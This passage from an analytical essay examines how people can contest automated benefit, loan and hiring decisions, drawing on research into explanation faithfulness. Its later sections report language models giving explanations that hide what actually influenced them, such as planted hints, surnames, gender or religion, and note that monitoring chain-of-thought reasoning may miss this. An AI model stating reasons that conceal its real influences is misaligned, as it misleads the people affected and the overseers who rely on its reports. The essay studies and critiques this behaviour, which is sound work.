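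Such an explanation would arguably already be unlawful because of its technical language, but one in plain language could still be useless. The EU court has ruled out complex formulas and exhaustive technical descriptions, and BEUC itself argues that the same standard applies to Article 86, since both laws provide a right to a meaningful explanation. However, the court was clearer about what falls short than about what is enough. A city could write in plain words that it had used the claimant's form, tenancy agreement and bank statements and had applied the income rule. She would then know which of her data it used and roughly what procedure it followed. The city could claim to have met the court's test, though she would have a good argument that she still did not understand the reasons.

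BEUC wants guidelines that tell deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why within a short deadline. BEUC also wants explanations to help people spot breaches of the AI Act, such as poor data or missing human oversight. That information is important, but most of it is the same for every claimant and would fit better on a public page about the system. The letter should start with what the city thinks the claimant did, because she may be about to fall behind with her rent and need to respond quickly.

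The city could lawfully base its refusal on either of two letters. This one cites only the rule:

> We have refused your claim for housing benefit. Section 4 of the Housing Benefit Rules requires claimants to declare all their income. You did not declare all your income.

This one gives her something to answer:

> We have refused your claim for housing benefit. Section 4 of the Housing Benefit Rules requires claimants to declare all their income. The repayment of a loan does not count as income. Your bank statements show transfers of €400 from the same person on 3 March, 3 April and 4 May, which you did not declare. We concluded that they were income because they were regular and came from a private person. We have no document showing what they were for. If they repaid a loan, you can send us a record of the original payment, a message from the person who repaid you, or any other evidence.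 We will then stop counting them as income, and you will qualify on the other information we have. An AI system read your documents and drafted this decision, and a caseworker confirmed it.

The longer letter separates what the city saw from what it concluded. The claimant agrees that the three transfers took place and disputes only that they were income, so she can challenge that conclusion directly. Listing acceptable evidence also helps her, because she may not realise that a friend's message would count. The list has to allow for other evidence, since people who lend money to friends often keep no records.

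The promise that she will qualify is the hardest part for the city to write. Before making it, the city would have to run the claim again without the transfers and see whether the agent grants it. If the agent then refuses it because of a gap in her tenancy papers, the letter must also mention the gap so she can deal with both problems at once.

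## What information lets a person overturn a decision

With the longer letter, the housing claimant knows which payments to explain and what will happen if she can. Much research on explaining automated decisions aims instead at *recourse*, advice on what to change to get a better decision next time. A bank might tell a rejected applicant to pay off her credit card and apply again. This advice assumes the bank was right to refuse her. The equivalent for the housing claimant would be to apply again once her bank statements no longer show the transfers. She might then get the benefit, but she would have lost months of it, and the city would still have her on record as having hidden income.

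Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat contestability as the counterpart of recourse. A refused loan applicant who follows good recourse advice becomes more likely to repay and then gets the loan. An applicant who contests the refusal claims that she would have repaid without changing anything, so she needs evidence that the refusal was wrong when the bank made it. The bank has little incentive to give her that evidence.

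### Two standards for a correct decision

Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people who will repay. For an applicant *i*, let *y* be 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not. The *normatively correct* decision is the one that matches this fact:

$$d^*(i) = y^{(i)}$$

"Normatively" refers here to the bank's own aim, whether or not that aim is a good one. The bank cannot see the future, so it relies on features *x*, such as her income and debts, and chooses a threshold *τ* for how likely repayment must be. If *p(x)* is the true probability that someone with those features repays, the *epistemically correct* decision is

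$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is what her features warrant at the level of risk the bank has accepted. But the bank does not know the true probability either. It has a model's estimate, written *p̂*, and a record of her features, *x̃*, which may contain mistakes. The *actual decision* is therefore

$$\hat d(\tilde x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

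Suppose the bank lends when the probability of repayment is above 80 percent. Among people with this applicant's true features, 85 percent repay, so the epistemically correct decision is to lend to her. But her record includes a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, so the model estimates her probability at 74 percent and the bank refuses. She can contest the refusal on epistemic grounds. She can also contest it on normative grounds if she would in fact have repaid, but if she would have lost her job and defaulted, the refusal was normatively correct by luck.

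Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the person | Overlooked facts that override the rest |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not what her true features warrant | Wrong facts in her record, or equally good models that disagree |
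| Somewhere contestability | Some case close to hers gets the wrong decision | A counterfactual or Anchors explanation that clashes with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some case close to hers | A LIME explanation that clashes with a sound intuition |

If the bank's record of her is accurate, an epistemically wrong decision implies both of the "somewhere" errors, but not vice versa. Almost every model makes mistakes somewhere, so finding one nearby does not show that the bank should reverse this decision.

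### What explanations reveal about nearby cases

Three common methods explain a model's decision by changing the inputs and watching what happens to the output:

- A *counterfactual explanation* describes a case very similar to the person's that would have received the opposite decision, such as the same application with an income €200 higher.
- *LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The sign of a weight indicates whether raising that feature pushes the output up or down near this case.
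- *Anchors* looks for a few conditions that are enough to fix the decision, so that nearby cases meeting them almost always get the same result.

Many researchers hope that people can spot a model's mistakes by comparing such explanations with common sense, for example that very similar applicants should get the same decision, or that asking for a bigger loan should not improve anyone's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even when the intuition is right, an explanation that conflicts with it proves only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases, not that it decided this applicant's case wrongly.

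They show this with an invented model that has a single feature, *x*, between 0 and 1. In lending terms, an applicant's true chance of repaying equals *x*, and the bank wants to lend to everyone above 0.5. But its model estimates the chance as

$$\hat p(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x < 0.5 \\ 2 - 2x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The estimate rises to 1 in the middle and then falls back to 0, so the bank lends only to people between 0.25 and 0.75.

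A bank refuses a loan to an applicant with a 20 percent chance of repaying. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with a 26 percent chance, and she objects that two such similar people deserve the same decision. She is right, but the bank's mistake is approving the person with a 26 percent chance, who is also unlikely to repay.

At 0.60, LIME gives the feature a negative weight because the model's estimate falls as *x* rises. The true chance of repaying rises with *x*, so the model's estimates must be wrong near that point. The model estimates this applicant's chance of repaying at 0.80, but her true chance is 0.60. Both numbers are above 0.5, so the bank is right to lend to her.

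For the applicant at 0.55, Anchors gives the condition that everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 gets a loan. This conflicts with the sound rule that nobody below 0.5 should get one, and the bank does wrongly lend at 0.49, but its loan at 0.55 is still correct. The applicants at 0.60 and 0.55 have nothing to complain about, but if we swap approval and refusal throughout the example, the same arithmetic gives correct refusals with equally suspicious explanations.

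The intuition may also be wrong. A lender can justifiably treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult. People with very high incomes are sometimes in unstable self-employment, so earning more does not always make repayment more likely.

Freiesleben and colleagues also trained a model on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. It refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. The model is clearly flawed. It was right about 68 percent of the time, while lending to everyone would have been right 70 percent of the time, because 70 percent of the people in the data were good risks. These flaws are a strong reason to stop using the model, but they do not show whether this applicant was a good risk.

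### Ten equally good models

Suppose a bank trains ten equally accurate models by the same procedure, varying only the random starting point and the sample of past loans. For one applicant, six models produce a refusal and four an approval. The bank happens to use one of the six, so it refuses the loan. This is an example of *predictive multiplicity*, where equally well-supported models produce different results for the same person.

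Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure such disagreement with a *conflict ratio*, the smaller group of models divided by the total:

$$c = \frac{\min(n_{\text{approve}},\, n_{\text{refuse}})}{n} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.4$$

The ratio is 0 when all models agree and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they split evenly.

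Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the ratio limits how reliable the bank's method can be for this applicant. Four of the ten models approve her and six refuse her, so at least four are wrong, whichever decision is epistemically correct. A bank that picked one of the ten at random therefore had at least a 40 percent chance of picking a model that misjudges her. The proof assumes that her record is accurate and that the bank has no good reason to think its model is better than the others.

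However, the 40 percent figure is the chance that a model picked at random from the ten would approve her, not the chance that her refusal is wrong. The refusal is wrong only if approval was correct, and the split alone cannot show how likely that is. If six of the ten models would approve another applicant and the bank used one of them, he would have had the same 40 percent chance of the opposite decision, yet few people would say that he should lose his loan. Ten models are also a small sample. If only 20 percent of all the models that this procedure could produce would approve her, a set of ten would still contain four or more approvals about 12 percent of the time.

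The result also depends on which models the bank compares. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that training every model on the same data hid many conflicts that resampling the data revealed. In their main experiments, they counted a model as comparably good if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best. A stricter limit than this generous one would probably reveal less disagreement. They also warn that a ratio of zero may only mean that the models were too similar.

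They recommend that a person examine high-conflict cases, but do not say that the applicant should win. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. They built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and tested them on people released in 2019. On average, two randomly chosen models agreed about a person 91 percent of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent of people. Two randomly chosen models from the ten in the loan example would agree about the applicant only 47 percent of the time.

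Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal" because prisoners automatically get what a successful objection would have achieved. It follows the criminal law principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour, and prisoners don't have to find out that a more lenient model exists.

The policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly marked as risky from 43 to 28 percent compared with Singh and Castillo's original single models, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 percent. Part of the improvement may have little to do with disagreement between models. About 55 percent of the people in the training data had reoffended, against 29 percent in the test data, so the single models probably overestimated risk, and almost any reduction in scores would have helped. The policy also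 decides in the person's favour if even one of the 78 models dissents, so an institution that trained more models would have to decide more cases that way.

A bank has weaker reasons to adopt this policy, since a loan that an applicant cannot repay harms her too. It should start with the estimates behind the six-to-four split. If the bank lends above an 80 percent chance of repayment and all ten estimates fall between 78 and 82, she is a borderline case and the bank may have to use its judgement. If six models estimate her chance at 50 percent and four at 95, the bank knows too little about her and should ask for more information. The split should trigger a review in either case, but it does not by itself justify a reversal. A split would more easily justify one where an institution has to prove its case. For example, a school that accuses a student of cheating can hardly claim proof when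 four of its ten best models classify her as not cheating.

### Wrong facts and missing facts

Evidence that the decider used wrong facts is usually more decisive. The applicant who was assigned her namesake's debt can show that it is not hers and ask the bank to run the model again without it. If the result changes, Freiesleben and colleagues argue, the bank should reverse its decision. The argument assumes that the model gives the right answer when it has the right facts, but a bank that relies on the model can hardly deny this. To use this argument, people must be able to see the data held about them. Freiesleben and colleagues also want them to have *what-if access*, the chance to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. They say the GDPR arguably gives people a right to both.

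Legal disputes suggest that evidence about how a system works matters more than a good explanation of its decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases with a result, challengers who obtained evidence about the system succeeded 93 percent of the time, while those who obtained none succeeded in one case out of 11. Four challengers received detailed explanations but no such evidence, and all four lost.

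Stewart warns that these figures do not show that access causes success, because lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove and challengers with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. The coding adds to the problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People who can do that probably have better cases anyway.

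Stewart proposes letting people submit up to about 50 altered versions of their own case to the same version of the model that decided it. In an invented example, Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant, scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but Maria would not automatically get the job. Requiring a justification rather than a job offer seems right, because the change in score shows that the year mattered but not whether the employer had a legitimate reason to consider it.

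Sometimes the recorded facts are accurate but incomplete. A student accused of cheating can produce early drafts and a version history that the detection software did not analyze. Freiesleben and colleagues call this *overruling evidence* because considering it changes which decision the facts warrant. They appeal to the philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that a decision-maker with ideal predictions will, on average, make no more mistakes after considering extra facts.

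The proof works when the threshold is 50 percent, but not in general. Take 100 applicants who each have an 85 percent chance of repaying. A bank with a threshold of 80 percent lends to all of them, and 15 default. Suppose the bank instead learns beforehand that 50 of them are certain to repay and the other 50 each have a 70 percent chance. It now refuses the second 50, of whom 35 would have repaid, so its mistakes rise from 15 to 35. The bank still benefits, because a threshold of 80 percent counts one default as equal to four wrongful refusals. The case for considering extra evidence therefore still holds if mistakes are weighted by how serious they are.

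Overruling evidence is also harder for an applicant to use than a corrected record. The bank doesn't have a model for every document she might send, so she has to explain why hers should change the outcome, and this often becomes a negotiation.

### Enough to reopen a case, or enough to win it

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also separate contestability from recourse and from the question of whether anyone should use the model at all. They define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish a *triggering standard*, which requires enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to start a review, from an *overturn standard*, which requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues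 ask what should make a decider change its decision.

Much of their apparent disagreement comes from this difference. An applicant who discovers that the bank would have accepted her if she had requested a larger loan has found a serious possibility of error, and the bank would be unreasonable to dismiss it. But she has not proved that she deserved a loan.

The other source of disagreement is discrimination. Suppose a rejected job applicant learns that the employer's model would have given him an interview if he had been white and otherwise identical. Huang and Grote think this alone can be enough for him to contest the rejection. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside, and their definitions would not capture this one. If race helped to predict the outcome in past data, the rejection could be epistemically correct and still be discriminatory. The counterfactual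 concerns the grounds for this decision, so the applicant does not have to show that the model's prediction was inaccurate.

Getting the right counterfactual is difficult because many can be true of the same decision. The employer could choose to disclose only that the applicant would have succeeded with a PhD. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem, a name that other researchers use for equally accurate models that disagree. The number of possibilities to check also grows quickly. A model might accept a white man while rejecting anyone who differs from him in race or sex, so one has to test changing both features together as well as each alone. With ten forbidden features, there are 1,023 combinations to test even if each feature has only one alternative value.

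Huang and Grote's other examples fit the categories of Freiesleben and colleagues well. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. A counterfactual might reveal the mistake by chance, but showing her the records would be much simpler. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. His diagnosis is overruling evidence because it means the usual reasoning does not apply to him.

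Huang and Grote, like Freiesleben and colleagues, conclude that people should be able to put their own questions to the model. Huang and Grote worry more about who controls the process, and they assume from the start that an institution may want to hide its mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that a bank and a creditworthy applicant both want an accurate decision, though they acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial. Like Vredenburgh, Huang and Grote would also provide caseworkers, because someone with a limited number of questions may not know which ones to ask. But allowing more questions makes it easier to extract private data or copy the model, and caseworkers cost money. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this risk and expense is tolerable.

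### Disputing what the rule means

A loan decision depends on a prediction, whereas the housing claim depends on past facts and the meaning of a written rule. The correct decision is the one that the rule, properly interpreted, requires given the true facts. A claimant can therefore show that the city had the facts wrong, or that it misread the rule even if its facts were right.

The refused claimant disputes what the three transfers were. Her friend's message could settle that factual question, because the rule excludes loan repayments altogether. In a loan application, by contrast, extra evidence usually only shifts a probability.

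Comparing models would be a poor way to find the city's mistake. Ten models given only her bank statements might all refuse her, giving a conflict ratio of zero, and all ten would be wrong because none had the friend's message. What-if access would be more useful because it would let her check the city's promise that she will qualify once it stops counting the transfers.

Suppose the city accepts that she lent the money and got it back, but its agent counts a payment as a loan only if there is a written agreement. More proof of the payments will not help her. She has to argue that the rule does not mention a written agreement, and that counting returned money as income defeats the purpose of the exception. She can do this only if she knows how the agent interpreted the rule, so the city's letter would have to state it.

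Language models often give different answers about how to apply the same rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles. For 20 of the rules, at least one model's answer differed from the others' in more than half of the conversations. Many of these rules are far vaguer than a benefit rule. One requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the models' answers about it differed in more than 85 percent of cases. The city should therefore expect less disagreement about what a loan is. But small changes in wording may still affect the answers, as they do in content moderation. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that legal interpretations were unstable when questions were reworded with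 their literal content kept as constant as possible.

He and colleagues also found that telling the models how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose, usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules. The city could use the same technique to check whether a claim depends on how the rule is interpreted. It would run the claim several times with an instruction that only written loans count, and several times with an instruction that informal loans count too. If the result changes, the dispute is about what the rule means, and more bank statements won't resolve it.

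A vote among models cannot settle what an unclear rule means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Asking a model for the ordinary meaning assumes that there is one correct answer and the model can reliably supply it. If ten models split six to four on whether an informal loan counts as a loan, the city would learn that its rule is unclear. Someone with authority to interpret the rule would still have to decide whether it covers money lent between friends, and the city would then have to apply that answer to every claimant.

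## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

The housing claimant's letter says her claim was refused because of three undeclared transfers. Suppose the city tests the agent before posting the letter. Staff run her file 100 times, and the agent refuses the claim in 96 runs. When they delete the transfers, it nearly always grants the claim, so the transfers mattered. When they put the transfers back and change only her surname, it refuses in only 30 runs. Whenever it refuses, it cites undeclared income and never mentions a name.

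The copy with the new surname is a *counterfactual case*, which is a case copied with one fact changed. Reading the letter more carefully would not have exposed the problem, because everything in it matches the bank statements. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, examines whether a model's assessments fit the applicant's résumé, and notes that a good fit does not show how the model reached its decision.

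*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model's explanation can be unfaithful. An explanation is *incomplete* if it omits something that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites something that did not. The agent's reason is sound but incomplete, since it leaves out the influence of the claimant's surname. She can still contest the reason, because proof of the loan would win her the benefit. The omission mainly harms people with her surname who cannot document a payment, because the agent gives others without documents the benefit of the doubt.

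### Why a fluent reason can be false

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by producing text that plausibly follows the text before it. It does not look up a record of how it decided. Any explanation of a few sentences also has to leave out most of the huge number of small calculations that produced the decision.

Majumdar and colleagues asked each model for its moderation decision first and for an explanation in a later message. By then the model could read the policy, the post and its own verdict, and could write a justification from those alone. Such an explanation cannot have caused the decision, though it may still describe the cause correctly. Many newer models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The answer can then depend on the working, but the working may still be incomplete.

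Sometimes one program makes the decision and another writes the letter explaining it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives an example in which a scoring model refused a loan and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanation from a list of the factors that had counted most. The letter correctly named the 48-month repayment period as the main factor, and researchers could check its figures and the order of its factors against the list. Without such a list, the second program has to infer the factors. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that language models' own rankings of what mattered in credit decisions generally matched the scoring model's rankings poorly. A lender that uses two programs should therefore give the one writing the letter the factors behind the decision.

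### When there are several reasons

A true reason can still be useless to the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States with assets above the $100,000 limit. The family also owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone rules it out. The model Gemma-4-12B explained the refusal by citing only the assets. If the family reduced its assets or proved the figure wrong, it would be refused again because of the home.

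Arunkumar had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, three of them for American benefits and student aid. When a refusal had several reasons, 37 percent of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason cited nothing the person could change to get a different result. The best commercial models cited enough for the person to get a different result in 92 to 99 percent of such refusals, but most of the strongest models fell below 80 percent when four or more independent reasons applied. Language models that checked whether the stated reasons were correct passed nearly all the explanations. A strong model could spot the useless explanations when Arunkumar asked it whether acting on them would work.

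Overlapping reasons also make it harder to say what "faithful" means. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these tests start from *s(x)*, the probability that the model gives to its own answer. One keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation cites (*R*), and the other deletes them:

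$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R) \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R})$$

The first test measures how much the probability of the answer falls when the model sees only the cited parts, and the second measures how much it falls when those parts are removed. A faithful explanation should score low on the first, because the cited parts are enough to support the answer, and high on the second, because the answer is much less likely without them. Suppose the claimant's file contains both the transfers and a gap in her tenancy papers, and the agent's probability of refusing is 0.96. With either fault alone, it is 0.95. A letter that cites only the transfers then scores 0.01 on both tests, so it looks faithful on the first and unfaithful on the second.

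Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test must depend on the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs the second test because it shows whether removing the stated reason would change the result, and this letter fails that test.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to models' instructions, such as a claim that an expert favoured a particular answer, and found that these features changed the models' answers without appearing in their explanations. They also asked questions that the text did not answer about two people who differed in a trait such as race or disability. The models sometimes relied on stereotypes to choose an answer but gave other reasons for it.

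Researchers have since turned the first method into a standard test:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A".
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how often its explanation acknowledges the hint.

Models that reason before answering do better on this test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with six kinds of hint and found rates between 39.7 and 89.9 percent.

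Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint. These keywords appeared in about 87.5 percent of the models' working but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. The measure is rough, and Young reports that three ways of classifying the same explanations gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but the gap is still large. A refusal letter resembles the final answer, so a city that stores only its letters may be discarding the better evidence of the model's reasons.

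Young's hints were part of the question, but the housing agent reads documents, where influences seem more likely to go unmentioned. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, for instance that the user was politically conservative. They put it either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returned. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to have written that it was deciding to do so if the information came from the tool. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce it. The questions were matters of opinion, such as a vote on resettling refugees, so the figures may not carry over to benefit claims.

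Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as false. They asked three small models the same questions many times. With the professor hint, one model had nearly a 90 percent chance of acknowledging the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They infer that a single explanation often omits the hint only because it is selective. The other two models stayed below 50 percent, and extra attempts barely raised the chance of acknowledgment when the hint was hidden in formatting or computer code.

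The objection is right about what "unfaithful" means, but it does little to help a claimant, because she receives only one letter. If the agent would mention her surname in one of 16 letters, the other 15 would still conceal it.

Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because better models are harder to mislead with a planted answer. A city cannot simply look up how its supplier's model performs. Davies and Bearman (2026) found in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

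### Changing one fact

The surname test changes something that real files contain, instead of planting a hint, and then checks whether the decision and the explanation change together. Luo and colleagues describe an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. It favoured the woman in 74 percent of cases. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it favoured the other applicant, who was now the woman, in 70 percent. The explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

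In that example the researchers already suspected gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for possible biases. A language model read 30 sample files and proposed features that might matter. For each feature, software wrote two versions of many files, one with the feature and one without, and the model under test decided both. A model's answers vary somewhat anyway, so a single changed decision doesn't show that the feature mattered. But if a feature has no effect, about as many decisions should flip in one direction as in the other. The researchers looked for a statistically significant imbalance, then discarded any feature that the model had cited in more than 30 percent of the flipped cases.

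The tests covered seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Factors the models did not mention had small effects, between about 1.5 and 6 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured the minority group. Two models also approved more loans when the application was written in a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where it changed the decision. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the ratio of debt to income as disqualifying in the first and as outweighed by good credit in the second. A surname could affect a decision in the same way, by changing how an agent interprets an ambiguous payment.

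These results are better evidence about institutional decisions than results from exam questions with hints, but they have limits. The loan and admissions files were synthetic, and the models date from 2025. Some rewrites may have changed more than the intended feature, which could affect even the direction of a measured effect. The filter also counts a feature as mentioned when a model writes that it is "not a factor", so a model could be influenced by a surname, write that it was not, and still pass.

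One-fact tests also suit moderation. *MIRAGE* (2026) includes a post about someone who made an off-hand remark at a public meeting, and changes only the phrase that identifies the person. The other facts, including 12 user reports, are meant to make it a close call whether to keep the post or send it for review. Borderline cases are the right ones to test because a person's identity is unlikely to change the decision when the violation is clear.

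### Predicting the next decision

A faithful explanation should also help someone predict what the model will decide in related cases. How much it helps is its *simulatability*. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this in four steps:

1. A model decides a case and explains its decision.
2. An observer, here another language model, sees the case, the decision and a similar case, and predicts the model's decision on the similar case.
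3. The observer predicts again after reading the explanation.
4. The model decides the similar case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) compares the improvement with the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Observers predicted GPT-5.2's decisions correctly 72.50 percent of the time without its explanations and 82.05 percent with them, so

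$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.8205 - 0.7250}{1 - 0.7250} = \frac{0.0955}{0.2750} \approx 0.347$$

The explanations eliminated about a third of the observers' mistakes. A score of 1 would mean the observers predicted perfectly, 0 would mean the explanations didn't help, and a negative score would mean the explanations misled them.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The cases came from seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs, and the cases in each pair usually differed in at most two features. Averaged over five observer models, the NSG ranged from 11 to 37 percent across the 18 models. Part of the shortfall from 100 percent is unavoidable because models sometimes decide the same case differently. For Qwen3-32B, which scored about 36 percent,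 the researchers estimated the highest achievable score at about 78 percent.

It is less clear that the gain comes from models knowing their own reasons. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models scored 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with the substitutes. The difference was smaller in the other families but always favoured a model's own explanations. The researchers take this as evidence of self-knowledge, which seems right, but most of the gain came from information that an outsider could supply.

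An average can also hide the cases that matter most. About 6 to 15 percent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Luo and colleagues measured NSG on questions where a planted hint had changed the answer, and got −8 percent for one model and −19 percent for another, though the first result could be due to chance.

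A small bias may not show up in the score. If a surname changes four decisions in 100, an observer who doesn't know about the bias can still predict the other 96. The city would need the one-fact test to find the bias.

### Whether people can use the explanations

The observers in that study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) instead asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question, such as "Do all birds fly?", then predicted its answer to a variation, such as "Do some birds fly?". They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

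| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

By the formula above, the NSG is about 5 percent. Participants made roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance, yet they became much more confident. Some abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation contained a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new question.

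The two studies measured different things, so their results only appear to conflict. They differed in who read the explanations. Hong and Roth also tested language models as observers, and these gained about 15 or 30 percentage points on average, depending on the observer. The explanations therefore contained usable information that people mostly failed to use. The studies also asked different types of questions. Mayne and colleagues' cases describe every patient or employee by the same few features, so a criterion stated for one case often applies to the next. Hong and Roth's variations sometimes changed a condition that the explanation never discussed. People did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly. GPT-4 is also much older than the best models in the other study.

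Neither study tested people on official decisions. Until someone does, a city has little reason to assume that explanations help its caseworkers understand the agent, and some reason to fear that they make caseworkers too confident in it. Hong and Roth's result applies less to the claimant, because she does not need to predict other decisions and can compare the letter with facts about her own life.

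### The comparison with human judges

People rationalise too, which again raises the objection that demanding more of a machine is a double standard. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character influenced the judges, yet none of them mentioned sympathy. The experiment does not show whether they hid this influence or were unaware of it.

Part of the answer is that a stated reason is more than a report of what caused a decision. It is also a ground that the institution commits itself to defending, and some of its value survives even if something else caused the decision:

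| What people use the reason for | If it did not drive the decision |
|---|---|
| Checking whether the rules allow a refusal on this ground | Still works |
| Demanding the same treatment as people in similar cases | Still works, if they can see those cases |
| Having the refusal reversed by disproving the ground | Works only if the institution may not substitute a new ground |
| Working out what to prove, or what will happen next time | Unreliable |
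| Discovering that an improper factor counted | Fails |

The third use depends on the appeal system as much as on the model. If a tribunal reverses any refusal whose stated ground turns out to be false, that ground determines the final outcome even though it did not produce the original refusal. But if the city can run the agent again and send a letter with a different ground, disproving the first one achieves nothing, as with a human official who always has another reason ready.

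The last two uses require a faithful reason, and faithfulness is easier to test in software than in people. Researchers studying the judges had to compare judges who had read different versions of the case, which showed what influenced the group but not what influenced any particular judge. The city can give its agent the same file under two surnames as often as it likes, and the agent keeps no memory of earlier runs. It is therefore reasonable to require the city to provide proof of a kind that nobody could obtain from a judge.

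The claimant might never ask for that proof. Once she wins the benefit with her friend's message, she has no reason to suspect that her surname counted against her. The next claimant with that surname may have lent the money in cash and have no message to send. She would lose her claim over a payment that the agent would probably have overlooked if she had a different surname, and her decision letter would mention only undeclared income.

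## Training models to give reasons that can be contested

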